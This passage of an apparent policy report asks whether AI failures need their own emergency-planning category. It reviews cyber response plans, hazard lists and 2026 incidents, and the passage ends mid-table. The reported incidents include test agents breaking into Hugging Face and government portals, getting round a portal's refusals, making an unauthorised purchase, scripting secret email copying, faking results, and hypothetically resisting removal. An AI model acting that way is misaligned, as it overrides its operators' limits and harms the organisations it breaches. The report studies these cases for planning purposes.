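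The definition does not require intent. The faulty controller in the power-cut example would qualify because it endangers the availability of computer-controlled infrastructure. A region-wide outage would probably count as significant.

Officials grade cyber incidents on a six-level scale. Level 0 (white) covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, level 1 (green) covers those unlikely to have wider consequences, and level 2 (yellow) covers those that could. Officials expect a measurable effect on areas such as national security, public safety or the economy at level 3 (orange), and significant consequences at level 4 (red). Level 5 (black) covers imminent threats to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. As with the tsunami merger, the levels depend on effects, so an AI failure could reach any of them without a change to the scale.

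The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* of December 2016 sets out how agencies work together. It is a strategic framework and leaves the detailed instructions to other documents. A draft revision, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), covers incidents from level 2 upwards and treats those from level 3 as significant. It divides the work into four parts:

- CISA leads the technical help for organisations whose systems are affected.
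- The Justice Department and the FBI lead the investigation and pursue whoever is responsible.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.
- The affected organisation runs its own response. If it is a private company, the federal government typically stays out of this part but keeps itself informed.

A White House committee, the Cyber Response Group, coordinates policy, and its member agencies agree on an incident's severity level. For a significant incident, the government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to organise the agencies' work. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also declare a significant incident, which opens a recovery fund if other resources are likely to fall short. The declaration lasts 120 days unless the secretary ends it early or renews it.

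An AI failure that counts as a cyber incident could therefore draw on lead agencies, a severity scale and possibly money without any new category. The draft covers only the cyber part of an emergency. Harm to people and damage to physical infrastructure are handled through the ordinary arrangements for domestic emergencies, including those under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law. In the power-cut example, CISA would help the electricity company with its computers while emergency managers ran the shelters, and neither would need to decide whether to call the event an AI disaster.

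The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends adding AI incident response to the "existing incident response doctrine" of the public and private sectors, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in response standards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this work also covers response teams' technical capabilities, such as the "fly-away kits" of portable equipment they take to an affected site.

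The plan also calls for CISA to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow in a cyber incident. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* explains that agencies' security chiefs would have to coordinate with their chief AI officers, senior privacy officials and the Commerce Department's AI centre. Another measure would create a centre where infrastructure companies share information about AI threats. Christopher Covino, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed it as part of a "nervous system" that would alert the government to such threats. Together, these measures would add AI provisions to several cyber documents, much as a single AI annex would.

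In November 2026, Newsweek reported that the United States had drawn up plans for a catastrophic "black" cyberattack. The article describes the 2016 plan and the 2024 draft, though its headline could suggest a new emergency plan prompted by AI. Public comment on the draft had closed in February 2025.

Matthews's article shows why one plan for both attacks and faults can be useful. It describes a wave of disruptions to flights, banking and government systems. Some involved cyber incidents, but officials had found no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations could install security fixes at "machine speed" and risk breaking their own systems, or wait and leave themselves open to attackers who use AI. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, blamed the outages on updates sent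 out too quickly to test properly, a familiar problem since the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. In a week like that, AI may have contributed to both the attacks and the accidental outages, and separate plans for each would force responders to sort the failures by cause while services were down.

The cyber arrangements also have weaknesses. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes three cases. Two fell short of the "significant" threshold despite their nationwide effects, and coordination suffered badly as a result. A faulty AI model that did moderate harm in many places could have the same problem. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Cyber Unified Coordination Group as an informal forum. CISA coordinates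 the national response but lacks clear powers to direct other agencies in a crisis. The think tank recommends planning for a physical operations centre, because a large AI-enabled attack would probably damage the digital communications that officials rely on.

Defenders of the existing categories can accept both criticisms. A new AI category would have the same weaknesses unless it came with a lower threshold and stronger powers, and the government could give those to the cyber system directly.

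### General resilience and AI as a normal technology

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson gives a broader reason to invest in general preparedness. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity makes it hard to foresee how small failures will interact. Tight coupling means that one part affects the next so quickly that operators have little time or spare capacity to correct an error.

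Jackson points out that companies are adding AI agents to systems that already have both properties. The agents act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, so he thinks people should assume that "normal AI accidents" will keep happening even with good precautions. In earlier work, he and a colleague described plausible incidents that would cost millions to billions of dollars. All fell well below a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out much of the benefit a country gets from AI.

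He therefore compares AI competition to a marathon that begins after the sprint to develop advanced AI. If accidents keep damaging the economy of the country that develops it first, a slower country that limits such damage could overtake it. His examples of how to build this endurance include civil defence and the preparations for terrorism that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies, infrastructure operators, local governments and individuals can all contribute.

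Jackson writes mainly about economic and military competition, but his argument is also relevant to emergency categories. If most AI accidents are frequent and moderate in size, a special class for AI disasters would rarely apply to them. A bank would handle a payment failure, and a port would handle a stopped crane, mostly under their existing plans. Spare capacity and practised manual procedures would help in both cases.

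His reasoning also partly supports the other side. If every industry records moderate losses under its own headings, nobody will see the total. This is an argument for labelling AI as a cause in incident records, which could be done without a new kind of emergency response. Perrow's theory also implies that planners can't list all the ways a complex system will fail, so an annex that relies on a fixed list of AI faults would soon be out of date.

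The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it widely, and they see AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They recommend resilience, including the ability to limit harm after a failure, over policies that depend on predicting a particular catastrophe. On this view, an AI failure in a chemical works is an industrial accident, even if the technology involved is unfamiliar.

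Supporters and opponents of a separate class disagree mainly about whether people can always switch an AI system off. If they can, an AI failure is much like other technical failures, however much damage it does. But if some systems can prevent this, the comparison with electricity fails in the cases where an emergency plan matters most. Planners can still use existing categories for the many systems that staff can unplug, even if they don't accept the essay's whole argument.

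### Plans for attackers and plans for faults

Critics object that cyber plans prepare people for human attackers and ordinary faults, and that an AI agent acting on its own fits neither. Investigators can identify a human attacker and try to disrupt or prosecute them. Engineers can take their time with an ordinary fault, because a broken program doesn't react to the search for the bug. An agent that breaks into a network without instructions may keep adapting as an attacker would, but with no criminal behind it.

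There is good evidence that US planners think mainly of attackers. In CISA's draft plan, the response tasks include finding the perpetrators, disrupting them and holding them accountable. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) describes a national exercise that year in which more than 2,200 people practised their response to a hostile campaign against critical infrastructure. The scenario included badly configured cloud services, but as weaknesses for the attackers to exploit. Staff who have practised only against a human attacker may lose time looking for one out of habit.

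Defenders reply that the framework covers more than the exercises do. The White House directive opens by listing malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as threats to networks. CISA's technical help doesn't depend on finding a culprit. Even measures for disrupting an attacker could be useful against an AI agent, since agencies can ask technology companies to close the accounts, servers and connections it uses. Responders would do much the same in the first hours whether the intruder was a person or a program.

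This answers the objection for agents that stop once they lose their access, but less well for an agent that has copied itself to unknown computers. Agencies could borrow methods from their work on self-spreading malware, which also survives on machines that nobody has checked. But malware usually follows instructions that its developers wrote in advance, while a capable agent could change its approach as responders tried to contain it.

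The cyber category also misses some less dramatic failures. If an ambulance service's AI model sends crews to the wrong addresses, the computers may be working normally, the data may be secure and nobody may have broken in. Only a generous reading of PPD-41 would make this a cyber incident. The health service could handle it under the existing category of patient safety, but a dozen ambulance services might each do so without discovering that they had bought the same faulty model. To find out, they would need a shared way of reporting AI faults, which neither a cyber plan nor a local health plan automatically provides.

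CISA expects to add sector annexes and plans for particular contingencies to its framework. An AI contingency plan would be the most direct way to keep these failures inside the existing system. The plan would need rules for who collects reports when no network has been breached, and for what investigators should do when a program breaks in without being told to. It would also need a test for when to end the response, because the draft leaves that decision to the lead agencies, and an AI system that appears to have stopped may still be running somewhere else.

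## The case for treating AI as a driver of other hazards

People who take this middle position see AI as a risk driver, much as climate change is a driver of floods and heatwaves, and think planners should revise the entries already on their lists. A power company, a hospital and a phone network can all adopt AI without creating a danger that is new to planners. Blackouts, medical errors and lost phone service all happened before AI, which mostly changes how often they happen and how bad they get.

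Suppose a risk register includes a scenario in which a region loses its mobile network for a day. If the phone company now lets an AI tool adjust the network's settings, a bad adjustment could also cause the outage. If ambulance crews get their directions over the same network from an AI dispatch system, more people are exposed to an outage. If the dispatchers no longer practise with paper maps, the service is also more vulnerable. A planner would raise the scenario's estimated likelihood, add ambulances to the list of services that would fail and schedule practice with paper maps.

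The revision could also lower the risk, since the same tool might spot a failing phone mast before it breaks. The UK Government expects that well-tested AI could help predict hazards and speed up disaster recovery. A class limited to AI failures would leave out these improvements.

### What hazard experts said in 2023

The middle position has some support within the UN system. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for UNDRR, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) looked for hazards that could grow into a global catastrophe. They define a global catastrophe as an event that governments and companies together could not control and that might kill at least 10% of the world's population. They admit that the 10% threshold is arbitrary. By their estimate, COVID-19 killed about 0.1%, a hundredth of that threshold.

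They first reviewed the academic literature on catastrophic risk, then surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR about the 302 hazards on the international list at the time, and used 254 of the responses. Other experts challenged the method and commented on the results in two online consultations, one before the survey and one after. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation where two of the authors worked, paid for the review and the survey.

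The authors picked the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, for example, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. The ten were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards related to the "internet of things" (ordinary devices connected to the internet);
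- international armed conflict, and environmental degradation from conflict.

High agreement does not mean that a hazard is likely or would kill many people. A hazard also needed only five responses to be counted, so a few like-minded specialists could have put one in the top ten. That may be why algal blooms, which mostly kill fish and poison shellfish, appear alongside nuclear war.

Respondents could not rate AI because it was not among the 302 hazards listed, but they raised it themselves as an omission, along with climate change. Stauffer and colleagues think both were probably missing because these topics group many hazards together or are still emerging. They call climate change an amplifier and AI a "transformative process", and write that both could create, modify or amplify other hazards, as well as people's exposure and vulnerability to them. For instance, an AI system used in military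 decisions might escalate a crisis by mistake, and one used to detect outbreaks might miss the start of a pandemic. The list already includes the eventual disaster in both cases, a war or an epidemic.

This evidence is weaker than it may look from the 254 responses. Stauffer and colleagues do not report how many people named AI, and they recruited respondents for their knowledge of the listed hazards, such as floods, volcanoes and diseases. Their discussion of AI relies on the literature of the time and includes ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat among its examples of powerful systems. The survey still shows that some hazard specialists had noticed the gap by 2023. The paper is weaker support for treating AI only as a driver, because it also calls AI a "transformative hazard" at one point.

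### AI in the 2025 hazard profiles

Stauffer and colleagues suggested that the editors of the hazard list consider the missing drivers in their next update. Two of Stauffer's co-authors, Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council, later helped lead that update. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part. The updated list still has no entry for AI, nor does it have one for climate change. Given who was involved, AI's omission is unlikely to be an oversight.

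PreventionWeb sorts the 50 technological hazards into six clusters: construction and structural failure (15), waste (11), industrial failure (9), cyber hazards (7), transport accidents (5) and radiation (3). None of the 50 hazard titles mentions AI, algorithms or automation. The UNDRR and International Science Council editors include an annex that matches the 2021 codes to their 2025 successors. It lists the old cyber entries for "disrupt", "outage" and the internet of things as "reorganized" and gives no new codes for them. One of the ten hazards that experts picked out in 2023 therefore no longer has its own entry in the 2025 list.

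Supporters of the middle position need the profiles for power outages, water supply failures and rail accidents to explain how AI changes each of them, rather than a profile with AI in the title. UNDRR's *Critical Infrastructure Failure* profile is an example of this kind of revision. It describes how infrastructure used to face mainly accidents and natural hazards and how digital connections have greatly widened the range of threats, which it illustrates with a forecast about security breaches. A sentence on faulty automated control could follow that forecast.

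The format of the profiles makes it harder to treat AI as a driver of other hazards. The editors distinguish triggering, in which one hazard sets off another, from amplification, in which one makes another more likely or more severe. For example, a tropical storm can trigger a landslide, and a drought can amplify the danger of wildfire. The diagrams added to the profiles in 2025 show only triggers, each labeled with its hazard number. AI has no number, so the editors can mention it only in the text. They acknowledge that their treatment of amplification needs more work.

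The distinction between amplifiers and triggers also shows where the driver position is weaker. It fits an AI tool that amplifies a hazard by making outages somewhat more frequent, but it fits less well when an AI controller triggers a particular outage by disconnecting a city's power lines.

### Testing AI against the rules for inclusion

Whether AI qualifies for the list depends on the proposed entry. The table applies the editors' three tests and their exclusions to three possible entries.

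| Rule | A faulty AI controller blacks out a city | An AI agent escapes its operators' control | The growing use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could affect a community | Passes | Passes, if the agent can reach systems people rely on | Passes |
| People can measure it in space and time | Passes | Doubtful | Fails |
| Measures exist for before and after | Passes | Doubtful | Passes in part, through testing and regulation |
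| It is not a driver, a cascade or a complex human activity | Doubtful | Probably passes | Fails |

The profiles already include malware, which can spread across the world unnoticed, and advanced persistent threats, which are intrusions designed to stay hidden for months. It would therefore be inconsistent to exclude an escaped AI agent because it could have copies in several countries or because nobody might know when the escape began. The lack of an agreed scale for AI failures doesn't rule them out either, since the profiles include a measure only where one exists. Gradual failures are harder to fit. If a hospital's AI model gets slightly worse at spotting urgent cases each month, staff may be able to count the harmed patients but never find a date when the event started.

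The faulty controller easily meets the requirement for measures both before and after an event, because engineers can test it before use and run the grid by hand if it fails. For loss of control, developers can limit an agent's access beforehand, but responders have had little chance to learn what works once it has escaped. Gruetzemacher sees no point in a response plan if regaining control is impossible, and by that reasoning the worst case would fail the requirement. AI failures that look most like ordinary accidents therefore qualify more easily than the ones that worry supporters of a new class.

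The blackout poses a different problem because it already has an entry. An entry for all AI-caused failures would put power cuts, train crashes and misdirected ambulances under one heading, but the editors leave out human activities that can't be reduced to one or a few hazards. The tsunami merger also supports keeping the blackout under its existing entry.

One existing entry, "natech", is a precedent for listing AI-caused failures separately. It covers technological accidents set off by natural hazards, such as an earthquake that cracks the tanks at a chemical works. The leak could go under "leaks and spills", but the cause changes the emergency because several tanks may crack at once, while the fire brigade is busy elsewhere and the water mains are broken. An entry for AI-caused failures would need a similar justification. The best candidate is a shared model that fails in many places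 on the same day and also disables the backup services.

### AI as a chronic risk in Britain

The British government has applied the driver approach to AI since 2023, when it began to class AI as a chronic risk. For its 2025 analysis of chronic risks, it decided that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for such risks. Officials gathered evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. As a result, the *Chronic risks analysis* describes AI and links it to other risks, but gives it no score that a planner could compare with the score for a flood.

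The AI entry deals mainly with "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers risks including biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and energy use. Officials connect AI to two acute risks: cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. In both, a person intends the harm. The entry has no scenario in which an AI system causes an emergency by malfunctioning or in which people lose control of one.

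The government also suggests an exercise for organisations using the analysis. Staff choose several chronic risks, write a short scenario that combines them, trace the effects over up to 20 years and agree on what to change. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays), and firms can't find enough skilled people to defend themselves. A hospital that tried this might decide to train more security staff. The exercise would be less useful for deciding what the night shift should do when an AI system that assigns beds stops working.

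The Cabinet Office minister told parliament in February 2026 that a departmental register of AI risks included loss-of-control scenarios, so somebody in government is responsible for thinking about them. But local planners take their scenarios from the national assessment, and the register helps them only if the department shares its contents.

The National Risk Register of July 2026 keeps the same approach, and leaves the owner of each acute risk to account for AI's effect on it. This makes sense because energy officials know more than AI specialists about how a grid fails, but it depends on each owner taking the task seriously. If a dozen departments each add a paragraph on AI, they may all miss that their sectors rely on the same model.

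The long gap between analyses is another weakness. The government plans to publish its next chronic risks analysis before the end of the current parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Four years is a reasonable gap for an ageing population, another of the 26 chronic risks, but a long one for AI, because the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months, according to the government.

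### Why a driver is hard to respond to

Supporters of a separate class object that if AI is treated as a driver of other hazards, nobody leads the response to it. The UK Government has lead departments for emergencies, but for chronic risks such as AI it gives only "example mitigations", which it warns may not represent current policy. The examples for AI are the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and two laboratories, one for AI in the health service and one for AI security research. All three do useful work before an emergency, but that is different from running the response to one.

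The objection is harder to answer for loss of control. If AI makes a cyberattack worse, officials can use the plan for cyberattacks. But suppose an AI agent copies itself to computers outside its developer's network and resists removal, and has not yet damaged anything. This matches no listed emergency, so planners would have had no entry to revise in advance. The first hours, before the copies spread, may also be the best time to act, and a government that waited for damage such as a blackout before choosing a plan would lose that time.

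Stauffer and colleagues give this objection some support. They write that AI amplifies risks in many fields and also poses "an existential risk in and of itself". They describe future systems that might improve themselves or develop a drive for self-preservation. AI would then be the source of the danger, and treating it as a driver of other hazards would miss the main problem.

### How far the comparison with climate change goes

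Defenders of the driver approach reply that climate change has no emergency response plan of its own either. Firefighters put out a wildfire the same way whether or not a warmer climate helped start it. Governments deal with climate change itself through other means. In Britain, the Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to assess climate risks every five years and publish a programme for adapting to them. In England, flood planners add an allowance to the expected peak flow of rivers, so that a wall built today will still be high enough later in the century.

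A driver can therefore have a responsible department, a legal deadline and a number that changes everyone else's plans. A government could do much the same for AI, for example by requiring the owner of every acute risk to assume that all services using the same AI model lose it on the same day. The water company, the ambulance service and the hospital would then each have to show how they would cope. This would address the worry that departments will overlook a shared weakness, without requiring a new class of disaster.

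Allowances for AI would be much less reliable than those for floods, which draw on long river records and on climate models that scientists have tested for decades. Nobody can yet calculate how much AI adds to the chance of a blackout, so planners would have to assume a figure to test their plans. That would still be useful, just as a reasonable worst-case scenario is useful to a supermarket chain.

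The comparison with climate change does not hold for loss of control. Climate change affects people through events that planners recognise, such as storms, droughts and rising seas. An AI system that escapes control might not cause a familiar kind of emergency until late in the process, if at all.

The hazard list's treatment of climate change suggests that planners can avoid this problem by calling something a driver and still listing particular events or forms of it as hazards. The UNDRR and International Science Council editors kept climate change off the list, but in 2025 they added a profile for marine heatwaves, long spells of unusually warm seawater that climate change is making more common. Antimicrobial resistance is an even closer precedent, because Britain treats it as a chronic risk and it also has its own international profile.

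For AI, this would mean revising the existing entries for power cuts, transport accidents and failures in health care, and writing a separate acute scenario for loss of control. Officials would have to decide how the system got out, which services it reached and how long it took to contain. They would have to rely on laboratory tests and whatever they could learn from AI incidents so far, whereas scientists describing marine heatwaves had years of sea temperature records.

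## Whether AI incidents so far differ in kind from software failures and cyberattacks

Officials can now base a loss-of-control scenario on real cases. In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their agents had got into other organisations' computers without being told to. Supporters of a separate class expect AI failures to adapt to the response, move faster than people can make decisions, cross borders, spread through copies of one model, leave governments dependent on private companies and remain unexplained for days. Failures that involved no modern AI have already shown most of these features, so the question is what the 2026 cases add.

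### Three large failures without modern AI

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio, where a software fault disabled the alarms in a power company's control room. For more than an hour, operators didn't realise that lines were failing after touching overgrown trees. Once the failures began to cascade, the blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario in about seven minutes and cut off some 50 million people. Power companies and grid operators led the repair, which took up to four days in some places, while cities, states and the province looked after the public. Canadian officials first suggested that lightning or a fire at an American power plant was the cause. A joint US-Canadian task force published the actual sequence of events about a month later and an interim report on the causes in November.

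On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that appeared to demand a ransom but destroyed data. It reached more than 60 countries within days. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and the White House later put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Police and security services handled the attack in Ukraine. No single body led the response in other countries, and companies mostly repaired their own networks. Security researchers traced the outbreak to a Ukrainian accounting program within about a day, but the US and British governments didn't publicly blame Russia until February 2018.

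A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike identified the cause within hours and led the repair with Microsoft's help. People had to fix many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

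All three events unfolded faster than officials could respond, and private companies had to do much of the repair. But none of the three adapted. NotPetya followed instructions written in advance, and the tripped power line and the bad update had no means of getting around defenses.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI case happened during a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that should have stayed in an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data, because they were trying to get past a hacking test. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according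 to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the attack but didn't know whose agents were behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI found an intrusion into its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

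The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's network. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026). OpenAI disputes the lawsuit's account. Even if the two-week figure is correct, it describes work by one company's security team, whereas the NotPetya cyberattack stopped ports and factories.

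The clean-up also depended on private companies in an unexpected way. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to study more than 17,000 recorded attack events, the models' safety filters blocked some of the analysis. Hugging Face ended the attack with help from a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A responder may therefore need one AI company's permission to investigate a failure at another, and an annex could arrange that permission in advance.

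The agents' behaviour was new even though the damage was small. The agents, not anyone at OpenAI, chose to target Hugging Face, a real company, as a way to do better in a test, and hundreds of them joined in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes such cases as "significant loss of control events" in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and points out that the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A UN scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. On that definition, Russell has a good case for the days before OpenAI noticed. But OpenAI began revoking the stolen credentials once it noticed, and the incident falls short of the stricter meaning of loss of control, in which regaining control is impossible or ruinously expensive. Only loss of control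 in that stricter sense would justify shutting down parts of a country's infrastructure.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

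Nobody in the Australian government knew about the breach for almost three months. Documents released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline, show where the time went:

- OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of past tests and training.
- It waited another 29 days before emailing the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public.
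- Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September.

The harm was that of a small data breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists much larger breaches in Australia. In 2022 the health insurer Medibank lost control of data on about 9.7 million current and former customers, and in 2024 a cyberattack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed information on about 12.9 million people.

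The delay should worry planners more than the stolen statistics, because an emergency plan starts when somebody notices a problem. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that this breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But some of the delay came from OpenAI's procedures, which a company can change. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

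### Breaches that the victims missed

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, with the earliest incidents in April. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* reports that two of the three victims hadn't detected anything. Anthropic did not name the organisations, and said that Claude had compromised their infrastructure with "basic techniques". In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during a security test.

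India followed on 15 October, when its cyber-response agency, CERT-In, said that AI models under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. In every case the AI companies had to tell the victims, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). CERT-In did not name the companies or count the people affected.

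These cases fit the existing cyber category quite well. The agents got in through familiar weaknesses that a human attacker could also have used, and organisations would defend against both in the same way. In The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, Sandeep Shukla, who directs an Indian technology institute, said the lesson was about "our organisations failing to do their job". CERT-In agreed that the weaknesses were conventional, but added that AI had exploited them faster, more exhaustively and on a larger scale than human attackers do. Its statement covered criminals who use AI as well as companies' runaway tests, so it is only partly evidence about AI-caused failures.

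AI systems in everyday use have caused more ordinary failures. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that a Meta employee followed inaccurate advice from an in-house agent, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data without authorisation. Meta blamed human error, because the agent had only answered a question. The article also describes at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business after an AI coding tool made bad changes. Both companies could treat these as software or security faults, and an outside emergency planner would have had nothing to do.

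More cases have come out since early October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May and June. In one, an agent bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made a purchase from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Both agents went ahead after writing down doubts about whether they should. In November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an outsider but never ran them.

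These incidents are stranger than a server crash and are useful evidence of how agents behave, but downloading statistics and writing an unused script fall far short of an emergency. Spain's data protection agency is investigating what may be a more serious case, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes the case as a reported breach, and it can't be counted as either a failure or a deliberate attack until the agency finishes its investigation.

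### How much tests and company reports can prove

Most of the serious cases happened in tests, which could overstate or understate the danger in everyday use. Companies often test models without all the safeguards that the public versions have. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), and its task was to find security weaknesses. A customer's office assistant doesn't have that task and is usually more restricted. On the other hand, no test put an agent in charge of a working power grid or hospital, so the tests provide little evidence about the damage an agent could do from inside one.

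The number of incidents depends heavily on who is counting:

- METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder.
- The security company Manifold lists 59 cases of agents taking harmful actions that their operators didn't intend.
- California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times, as YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports.
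- OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents.

A notified organisation is not the same as an incident, and a faked test result may harm nobody. The lists also overlap, so adding them would count some events several times.

Companies also leave out much of what a planner would want to know. In Manifold's 59 cases, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold has a commercial interest because it sells AI security, but METR also wants more openness and has asked for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

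The record of AI incidents is probably missing some cases, since many victims learned of a breach only because a developer went looking for it. Small companies that run agents may not keep logs good enough for such a search. Serious physical harm would be harder to miss. A hospital would notice if its ventilators stopped, though it might take weeks to find out that an AI system was the cause.

### The November outages that AI didn't cause

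If responders had to name the cause of a failure before choosing a plan, they could wrongly suspect AI, as US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did in November 2026. Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, all had breakdowns within five days. Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," meaning superintelligence. He was passing on a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, reports that the FAA switched off its newly installed network routers the next day. JPMorgan Chase attributed its problem to a software bug and Microsoft to a lack of network capacity.

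The FAA's failure was by far the most disruptive. It began at about 3.30pm on 13 November, disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres, and stopped departures nationwide until 8.15pm, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. It affected more than 1.5 million passengers and 18,000 flights over three days. On 1 December the FAA's head told Congress that the cause was a bad router installation in Arkansas, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

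Mullin's suspicion had some basis. Three days before the failure, the FAA had extended a new AI air-traffic tool to the airspace of all 22 centres. Officials said the tool had played no part, but they took 18 days to explain in detail what had gone wrong. Controllers couldn't wait for that explanation, so they landed about 3,500 aircraft with the radios and radar that still worked. They would have done the same if the AI tool had been at fault.

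The investigation also depended on a private company. The transportation secretary accused L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, of failing to hand over its logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to read them at its headquarters since the day after the failure. A government could easily have the same dispute with an AI developer, but it can also arise after failures that don't involve AI.

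### Scoring the events on the six claims

The table scores the main events against the six claims. "Untested" means that nobody noticed the event in time to respond, so we can't tell from it whether people would have responded too slowly. The scores are judgements, and a few could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Event | Adapted to the response | Outran human decisions | Had no single location | Spread through a shared fault or model | Private company held the means to stop it | Cause unclear for days |
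|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
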